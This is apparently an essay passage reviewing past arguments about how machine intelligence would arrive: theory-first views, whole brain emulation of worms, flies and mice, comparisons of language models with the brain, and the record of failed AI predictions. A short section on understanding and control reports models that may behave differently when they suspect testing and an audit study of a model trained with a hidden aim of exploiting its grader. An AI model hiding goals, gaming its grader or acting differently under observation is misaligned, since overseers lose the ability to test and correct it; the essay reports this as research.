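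The reply also concedes too much. Nearly all the theory it mentions was in textbooks by 2006. If that theory was enough, the claim that theory must come first gave Kassan no reason to doubt that AI was possible with what people already knew. If he meant a theory of intelligence itself, language models show that he was wrong to think builders needed one.

### Understanding as a condition of control

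Yudkowsky's warning about building AI without understanding it has held up better than his views on which research to pursue. He told the admirer of neural networks that even if someone could build an AI this way, they would have no reason to expect a good outcome. He also held that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has acquired the values its makers intended. In another 2008 text, he described a nightmare in which the field has mature, powerful techniques that nobody can make safe without redoing decades of work.

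One objection is that people manage many things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for seventy years before anyone knew how it works, relying on experience with patients. This objection is strong for most uses of AI today, where people can see and correct mistakes. It is weaker for a system that can tell a test from real use, because such a system, unlike a drug, could behave differently when tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

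Partial understanding may already help. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting faults in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Searching the training data helped as well as interpretability, and the teams knew there was something to find. Nobody has shown that understanding is necessary for control, but the case that it is necessary is far better than the case that it was necessary for capability.

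### The missing idea

John McCarthy, one of the four who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, held the mildest version of the theory-first view. In a study for Open Philanthropy of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found a 1977 article in which McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, he thought AI needed insight before grind. He expected it to take between five and 500 years. That range is so wide that the forecast is almost impossible to get wrong, but McCarthy meant it seriously.

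He had not changed his mind 27 years later. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether computers a thousand times faster, more axioms for Cyc or bigger neural networks would be enough, and answered no. "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas," he wrote. He worked on logic himself and thought success with it would bring an understanding of how to represent knowledge, but he allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level "without the understanding".

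Some of McCarthy's diagnoses failed. He blamed the weakness of Go programs on the lack of a formal way to analyse a position as separate parts that interact. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without such a formal analysis. It combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that had learned from games. McCarthy also asked what programmers must build into a machine before it can learn from books. Language models turned out to need very little built in, provided they are trained on vastly more text than any person could read.

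His general claim did better. The transformer was a new idea, and so was training a model to reason at length before it answers. In 2008, Hanson asked how many insights AI would need and imagined twenty, each doubling a system's effectiveness, for a total factor of a million. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers saved a factor of 352 in computing at the scale of 2023, which would make the transformer worth more than eight of Hanson's doublings. Whether that makes it an Einstein's idea is a matter of taste, but it did not come before the equivalent of the Manhattan Project, since much of its value appeared only when companies spent enormous sums on it.

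The argument is now that language models can never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report in March 2025, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey came before most of the past year's advances in mathematics and programming. The best-known critics disagree about how much has to change. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

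The most specific complaint is that models do not learn on the job. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, so the model can keep notes but does not acquire a skill as an employee does over months. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that further training cannot turn a system trained mainly to imitate into a true continual learner. McCarthy made a similar demand in 2004, writing that a human-level machine must be able to revise its concepts in light of experience without depending on people to do it.

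Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over this in 2026. One thought the obstacle was mainly commercial, because a company that let its copy of a model learn would have to start again with every upgrade, and upgrades come every few months. Another pointed out that the speed of learning also matters. An assistant that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five or ten, and nobody would have the patience to give that many.

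Alexander grants for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, and denies that this puts AGI far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years can expect to last about t more. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in the gap between two breakthroughs, the chance that the next one comes within w years is

w / (t + w).

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the chance of something equally important is 25 per cent within three years and 50 per cent within nine. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is 25 per cent within about five years.

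The arithmetic is right, but the same formula leaves a 25 per cent chance that the successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years. It also leaves out what researchers have learned. In 2006 the multilayer perceptron, which Alexander dates to 1967, was 39 years old, and the formula would have given a chance of about 9 per cent that deep learning would arrive by 2010. That estimate is better than Kassan's confidence that nothing would come of neural networks, but it would not have been useful for planning.

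Alexander has a stronger argument about computing power. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that a new method invented now could use the computing power companies already own. This holds if the method runs well on the same chips and can learn from the data companies have, which is likely for a relative of today's networks but much less certain for the kind of hybrid Marcus wants. Alexander also expects companies to neglect rival ideas while language models keep improving with scale, and to try them all at once if that stops. If a company then adds continual learning to a language model, both sides will be able to say they were right, because nobody has settled how large a change counts as a new paradigm.

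## Copying the brain as the route to machine intelligence

People who doubted that anyone would soon find the missing ideas could still hope to build machine intelligence without them. Brains already think, so engineers might copy one without first explaining how it works. In the 2000s, "copying the brain" could mean any of three projects, and writers often cited progress in one as evidence for another.

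Whole brain emulation would reproduce one particular brain in software, which requires a vast amount of data but fairly little theory. Reverse engineering doesn't require copying every cell of a particular brain, but it is impossible without theory, because it means discovering the principles by which brains work and programming a computer to follow them. The loosest approach borrows a few ideas from neurons, such as connections that strengthen with experience, and keeps whatever proves useful. It needs only modest amounts of data and theory, but its researchers have no particular reason to expect that their machine will think.

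### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) was the first thorough study of what emulation would take. It grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford with specialists in brain scanning, computing and neuroscience. It followed a standard proposed by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wanted anyone designing an untested technology to list its assumptions and the experiments that would check them.

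They distinguished emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also depends on the input I, and which produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A simulation of a brain only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. An emulation must also change its internal state by the same rule as the brain, although it may encode that state differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

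Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates how strong each one is. A computer then runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated room. Most people at the workshop thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size, so storing one byte for each would take a billion terabytes.

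Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, the assumption that a model of the brain can safely leave out details below some level. A programmer can reproduce an old computer by copying what it does with its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits, because the small-scale details do not affect the result. In turbulent water, small eddies grow into large ones, so a model cannot leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence in this respect.

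*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from large functional modules down to quantum states, and estimates the computing power each would need. Some of these levels appear below, each with two estimates of the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. The first estimate follows the trend in supercomputer prices, and the second follows the slower trend for ordinary computers.

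| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages along each cell | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 8 | Proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
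| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

The figure for level 4 looks like a mistake, because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each and a thousand steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. An error of that size moves the dates by only four to six years, while the choice of level moves them by decades. In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6.

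The slower trend has been more accurate. With a budget of a billion dollars instead of a million, the two dates for level 4 become 2008 and 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier, which cost about 600 million dollars, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough, and that emulation of simple mammals could come one or two decades sooner. They expected the main constraints to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

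### Why emulation looked like the surest route

Someone emulating a brain has to know how its parts behave and connect, but not why the whole is intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that a database of low-level facts, plus the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough. If intelligence comes from those parts, a correct copy will have it even if nobody can explain how. They did not claim that emulation required no theory, since researchers must still decide which facts to collect and how to test the result. They also saw an advantage in having a clear goal. Researchers could track progress toward emulation by counting the neurons scanned and comparing a model with the animal it came from, while AI researchers had no measure of how far they were from success.

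Hanson, who attended the workshop, had been making a bolder prediction since his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, that emulated people would arrive before anybody wrote an equally capable AI. He compared the problem of creating machine intelligence to moving a large program to a new kind of computer. Rewriting the program requires understanding all of it, but a programmer who understands only the old machine can write an emulator that runs the program unchanged. He worked out the economic consequences of emulated people in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*.

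Hanson also estimated how long ordinary AI research would take. He used to ask experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of speeding up. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he thought emulation would need about a century. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, he was betting that emulation needed only grind, while ordinary AI needed many insights.

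The argument overlooked the need to fund long, routine work, a gap that was visible at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that several of the necessary skills, such as reading a synapse's strength from an image, had few uses outside emulation and few people working on them. Funding is also harder to attract because hardly anybody would buy a partial emulation of a person. A mediocre language model, by contrast, can already draft letters, so its makers can sell it and build a better one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

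### Three promises with dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted "effective software models of human intelligence" by the mid-2020s and successful mind uploading by the end of the 2030s. He based the first prediction on reverse engineering the brain, arguing that scanners were improving exponentially and that researchers had already built working software models of some regions, including much of the pathway that processes sound. Zorpette and Horgan describe the same expectation as it stood in 2008, that within a couple of decades scientists would work out the brain's software and engineers would put its programming tricks into computers.

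Hawkins, whose new company, Numenta, had provoked Kassan's article, also wanted to reverse-engineer the brain. He thought every part of the cortex runs much the same procedure, which learns sequences and constantly predicts what comes next. Numenta planned to find that procedure and program it. Kassan summarised the plan as giving a machine artificial senses and letting it learn, and remarked that Alan Turing had suggested something very similar in 1948.

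Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the most exact promise. At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it in ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to model a small column of rat cortex in biological detail. The model had about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses and ran on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors.

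Going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion takes 23 doublings. Doing that in ten years would have required doubling the model's size about every five months, several times as fast as computers were improving. Copying a particular brain would have been harder than reaching that size, because the column was a statistical reconstruction. Markram's team knew roughly how many cells of each type belonged in it and how often they connected, but had not scanned any particular rat's brain.

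### What became of them

In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The following July, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it, and hundreds more soon added their names. They complained that its aims were too narrow and that its leaders had dropped much of the research on cognition. Mediators largely agreed, and a new board took control from Markram in 2015. The project then shifted to building atlases, databases and software for other researchers. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had cost about 600 million euros and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, but it had not simulated a whole human brain.

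Blue Brain published its main result in 2015, a model of 31,000 rat neurons with about 37 million synapses. The model reproduced several kinds of activity that experimenters see in slices of living tissue. This was respectable neuroscience, but the model had only about one three-millionth as many neurons as a human brain, and Markram's deadline was four years away.

Numenta's programs learned sequences and could spot anomalies in streams of data, but they never competed with deep learning on the tasks people cared about. The company later worked on making ordinary neural networks more efficient, and in 2024 it started an open-source project to try Hawkins's theory again. His central idea has held up better than his method. Language models acquire their abilities by predicting what comes next, which is close to what he thought the cortex does, but their developers didn't copy any procedure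 from the cortex.

Kurzweil expected effective models of human intelligence to come from reverse engineering the brain. By the mid-2020s, software could converse, reason and write programs, so a generous reader could say that such models arrived on time. But they were not built that way, and neuroscientists are still very far from working out the brain's software.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with 302 neurons, is the obvious test case for emulation. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing cells by hand on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which join cells electrically. The diagram combined data from several worms.

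Kassan argued in 2006 that "mapping is not the same as modeling". Biologists had studied the worm's nervous system exhaustively, yet he said that nobody had created a computer model of it. Japanese researchers had in fact simulated the worm's motor control the year before, but they had to estimate the missing electrical properties by machine learning, so their work tends to support his argument.

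OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began building a full model of the worm in 2011. Its simulated neurons can make a simulated body crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in the main version go only from neurons to muscles, so the neurons get no feedback from the body. A Chinese team added sensory feedback in 2024 with BAAIWorm. Their model has 136 of the neurons, each with detailed electrical behaviour, and a body with 96 muscles in simulated water. It moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it cannot do the other things worms do, such as learning to avoid a smell that once accompanied something harmful.

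It took 38 years to get from the wiring diagram to a model that covers under half the cells and performs one behaviour well, mostly because data were missing. Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by stimulating cells with light and recording how the others responded. The results often differed from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The largest family of these chemicals, the neuropeptides, has more than 300 members in the worm, and none of the simulations includes them. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

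Another approach is to train a neural network on recordings of worm neurons, without using the wiring. With data from 284 worms, such networks predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take data from about 8,400 worms.

### The fruit fly

Sandberg and Bostrom named the fruit fly as another promising target, and progress on it has been faster. In 2023 an international consortium finished a connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but correcting it still took 33 person-years.

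Philip Shiu and colleagues worked from an earlier version of this map, with more than 125,000 neurons. They tried about the crudest model anyone could build from it, as Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains. Each neuron has a voltage v that leaks back towards its resting value v₀ while inputs push it up or down:

τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + input.

When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and the same leak rate τ. They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i to c × Aᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if the synapses are inhibitory. They used the same constant c for the whole brain and found its value by trial and error.

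When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming. It should have failed if Kassan was right that each synapse needs at least ten thousand numbers. Another group trained a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system to detect motion. According to The Transmitter, the network accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to which images. In both cases the wiring revealed a great deal about function, more than many neuroscientists had expected.

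The claims grew much larger in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected Shiu's kind of model to a simulated body. Human Progress carried the launch announcement, which called the result the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But Eon Systems itself says the walking comes from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The brain model sends them a few simple commands, and they move the legs. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) adds that the brain model's connections never change, so this fly cannot form a memory.

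*The digital sphinx* (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the links between them. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a connectome produces the behavior, because the parts trained around it may produce it instead.

In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It has over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the legs and wings, which the earlier brain map lacked. Within days, programmers posted videos of a virtual fly playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not show a working path from the senses to the muscles. The *Beat Saber* fly had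 practised a single song so heavily that it made little use of its eyes and failed on other songs. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### Mice and people

In April 2025 MICrONS, a large American consortium, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. That volume contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they had the rare combination of structure and activity from the same animal. In a companion study, a neural network trained on such recordings predicted how mouse neurons respond to kinds of images it had not seen in training. By the roadmap's definition this network is a simulation, since it matches the neurons' outputs using its own rules rather than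 the brain's.

Computing is no longer the main difficulty in simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of the whole brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one or two terabytes of memory. One graphics chip can perform that many operations but doesn't have enough memory. Late in 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons in detail, representing an entire mouse cortex. They connected most of the neurons according to statistics because nobody has the actual wiring diagram.

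The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. It includes about 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked 104 of them. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish larvae.

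| System | Neurons in the map or model | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136 of 302 | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly, 2024 | Over 125,000 | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | 139,255 | The same, plus movement through separate controllers |
| Male fly map, 2026 | Over 166,000 | A map only |
| MICrONS mouse cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | A map, with recordings of activity |

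### Is a wiring map a working model?

Kassan's distinction between mapping and modelling has held up very well. A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes and how each cell responds. Electron microscopes also show little of the chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Researchers have to guess these values, borrow them from other species or fit them to recordings, and they can record only some of the cells. The largest share recorded at once in any animal so far is about 80 per cent of the brain, in larval zebrafish. In the worm, it is about half the neurons.

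*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* was wrong about the bottleneck. It predicted that computing power and funds for scanning would hold emulation back, but the computing for a fly or a worm has been cheap for years, and researchers still lack the data to set up the model. Sandberg and Bostrom did list how much function one can infer from a scan among their main uncertainties. They also proposed a good test, which no emulation has passed, of whether an emulation made from a scan of a trained animal's brain remembers the training.

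Kassan also complained that there was no realistic model of a synapse, a neuron or the way glial cells interact with neurons. That was exaggerated even in 2006, since physiologists had been writing equations for the electrical behaviour of neurons since the 1950s, but no model covered all the known chemistry. The fly results make this objection look weaker, because a model with hardly any chemistry got real circuits right, but they may not carry over to people. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring fixes most of what they do, while far more depends on learning in a mammal's cortex. An emulated human brain with every connection in place might not produce a person at all if the strengths of those connections were slightly wrong.

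Horgan objected that neuroscientists did not know how the brain encodes information. They disagreed about whether it uses how often neurons fire, the exact timing of the spikes or the synchronized firing of many cells, and Koch suspected that there was no universal principle. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to move robotic arms with signals from their brains, told Horgan that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. This is a strong objection to reverse engineering, which means finding such principles. Supporters of brain emulation can answer that a correct copy will use the right code whether or not anybody can read it. That answer is only partly convincing, because someone who does not know where memories are stored cannot tell whether the scan has captured them.

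### Artificial neural networks as a loose copy

A defender of the brain route can say that it succeeded in its loosest form, since the design of the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest clearly derives from biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at one position and angle, and others that respond to such an edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima stacked artificial versions of the two cell types in alternating layers, and from 1989 Yann LeCun trained networks of a similar design by backpropagation.

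Later methods drew less on the brain. The engineers who designed the transformer wanted to improve machine translation with a model that would run fast on parallel chips. Backpropagation came from calculus. It requires error signals to travel backwards through a network's connections, and Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons show no sign of doing this.

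Better support comes from experiments that compare language models with the brain areas that handle language. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues took recordings of brain activity from people reading or hearing sentences, and gave the same sentences to 43 language models. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a weighted sum of the model's internal activity to the recordings for some of the sentences, then used it to predict the responses to the rest. In one set of brain scans, the best models reached nearly 100 per cent of the accuracy that could be expected given the noise in the data. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain responses better.

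Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found a similarity in timing when they recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients listening to a half-hour podcast. Brain activity before a word began already carried information about what the word would be. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to pick new sentences predicted to raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had those effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

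The "nearly 100 per cent" is relative to a ceiling, which in those scans was a correlation of about 0.32, so even a perfect score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and found a more serious fault. The original study had divided the sentences into training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often ended up in different sets. Brain activity drifts slowly, so the recordings for neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. A trivial predictor that used only how close together two sentences were did better than the language models.

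Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued that language models' ability to predict brain activity is weak evidence for the usual interpretation, that the brain learns by predicting words. Networks trained to translate also predict brain activity well, so the match may show only that both systems have picked up useful facts about language. Critics also note that a large model trains on trillions of words, while a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million. But Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words matched the brain about as well as one trained on far more.

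The resemblance between language models and the brain's language areas is also weak evidence that AI succeeded by copying the brain. People with severe damage to these areas can often still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about other people. If language models resemble these areas, they resemble a part of the brain that does rather little of the thinking, which doesn't explain their skill at mathematics. In all these studies, engineers first trained a network to predict text, and neuroscientists then noticed that it had something in common with people who understand text. The engineers hadn't copied the brain, but the resemblance suggests that the network and the brain reached similar solutions to a similar problem.

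### Scoring the routes

| | Emulating a brain | Reverse engineering | Borrowing from neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Open: nobody knows which level of detail is enough | Fail: the principles did not emerge from better scanning | Pass: simple units with adjustable connections can learn a great deal |
| Inference | Pass: a faithful copy would have the original's abilities | Pass: someone who knew the principles could program them | Weak: a likeness to neurons was no reason to expect human abilities |
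| Conclusion | Open | Open | Largely pass for intellectual work, open for physical work |
| Timing | Fail for Markram; open for the roadmap | Fail for Kurzweil's mid-2020s | No agreed date |

Brain emulation had the soundest reasoning of any route to machine intelligence, but it has produced only a partial emulation of a worm, while the route with the weakest reasoning has produced systems that prove theorems. The inference behind emulation is sound partly because it assumes a perfect copy of a brain, which few people would deny would be intelligent.

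Hanson's claim that emulation would come first now looks wrong, even if emulation eventually succeeds. Machines already do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, and nobody has emulated a mouse. He underestimated how fast ordinary AI could improve because he extrapolated from the slow progress of the previous twenty years, during most of which researchers had little computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom had allowed that AI might overtake emulation. AI has since become one of the main tools for work on emulation. Neural networks now trace neurons through microscope images, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest ones make at most a tenth as many of the worst errors as earlier methods.

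## Arguing from the history of failed AI predictions

Hanson treated twenty years of slow progress as a guide to the next few centuries. Other sceptics argued from the whole history of the field. Researchers had promised human-level machines since the 1950s and never delivered one, so these sceptics saw no reason to believe the promises of the 2000s.

Past failures of AI prediction have been used to argue for a modest claim, that forecasts of AI are unreliable, and a strong one, that human-level AI will not arrive, or not for centuries. Sceptics often gave evidence for the modest claim and then stated the strong one as their conclusion.

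The modest version counts against confident sceptics as much as against confident believers. Someone who thinks AI forecasts are unreliable should doubt Kurzweil's dates, but also the veteran researchers who, according to Moravec, scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. The sensible response is to allow for a wider range of dates. Moving the whole range later would require evidence that forecasters usually predict AI too early.

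### Aeroplanes and Cyc

Kassan argued for the strong version by comparing fifty years of aviation, which produced jets and airlines, with fifty years of AI. The comparison depends on when each period starts. He counted aviation from 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, but AI from the Dartmouth proposal, when researchers had only decided to try. The English engineer George Cayley had sketched an aircraft with fixed wings in 1799, so aviation also went through a century of failure before the Wrights succeeded. In October 1903, about ten weeks before their flight, Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, and *The New York Times* then suggested that success might take one to ten million years.

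If the 2012 image-recognition contest was AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' 1903 flight, AI has had only 14 years to develop since then. Aviation had had the same amount of time by 1917, when pilots were flying biplanes over the Western Front.

Cyc is better evidence, because Lenat had given dates and percentages. By 1990 his group already expected less. Its "midterm report" described three possible outcomes for the decade, labelled good, better and best. According to Kassan, the good outcome met none of the original milestones, and even the best was only a foundation for true AI, in 2015. Guha later said the staff had been killing themselves to create "a pale shadow of what had been promised". Lenat was still defending the approach when he died in 2023.

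Kassan called Cyc the most serious attempt to reach human-level intelligence with symbols and rules, and argued that if any such attempt could succeed, this one would. The inference is fair for hand-written knowledge but barely applies to programs that learn. Guha blamed the way Cyc represented knowledge, and a neural network trained on text would not have that fault.

### What the early researchers promised

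Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the old predictions in context and found that the early optimism was real. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

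But people have exaggerated some of the best-known examples. Critics often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In the same passage, he said that people would keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem-solving. This makes his forecast about employment much more moderate, but it moderates his forecast about technology less, since he clearly thought machines would be able to do the work even where employing people remained more economical.

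The most colourful quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In the article, which was about the Stanford robot Shakey, Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981, so he may have misremembered in his own favour.

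Many researchers never shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent, the largest group, expected them to take longer. The largest group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022.

Shannon had been cautious a decade earlier. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, although he expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two.

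After about 1973, few experts promised human-level AI. A search for published predictions of when it would arrive found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated from computing power. Most of the excitement in the 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated 40 million dollars a year by configuring computer orders. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against promising too much. Lenat promised far more than most others in the field at the time.

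The record includes far fewer failed predictions than Kassan's "more than 50 years" suggests. A handful of prominent people made most of them over about fifteen years, and the field then became more careful.

### Dreyfus's reasons

Dreyfus also pointed to failures, but he explained them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the programs of the time worked by following explicit rules and searching through possibilities one at a time. People, he said, notice what matters without checking everything else, and they cope with words and scenes with several possible meanings. He therefore expected programs to do well on simple problems and then stall, and he compared their makers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon.

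After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when his argument applied only to a computer programmed with symbols and rules. A neural network also runs on a digital computer, but nobody has to write down its rules. Kassan made the same mistake in 2006 when he concluded that AI was futile because rule-based programs had failed.

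Few AI researchers answered Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented him. Armstrong and colleagues think he might have improved the field if he had been less hostile to its researchers. They also point out that, by any reasonable measure, the Dartmouth scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s, because they had the expertise and Dreyfus was a philosopher from outside the field. To have a chance of picking the right side, a reader had to examine each side's reasons rather than its credentials.

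### A database of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) made the first systematic attempt to assess how AI forecasters did in general, which anecdotes about Simon and Minsky cannot show. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the named year if a forecaster gave it even odds.

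The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. They gave some support to the popular joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Few predictions fit the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

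The paper also concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that recent forecasts resembled the 15 that had already failed, but both conclusions have turned out to have problems.

The comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the column that supposedly identified experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. An expert who gave an argument could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as one. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations:

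| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
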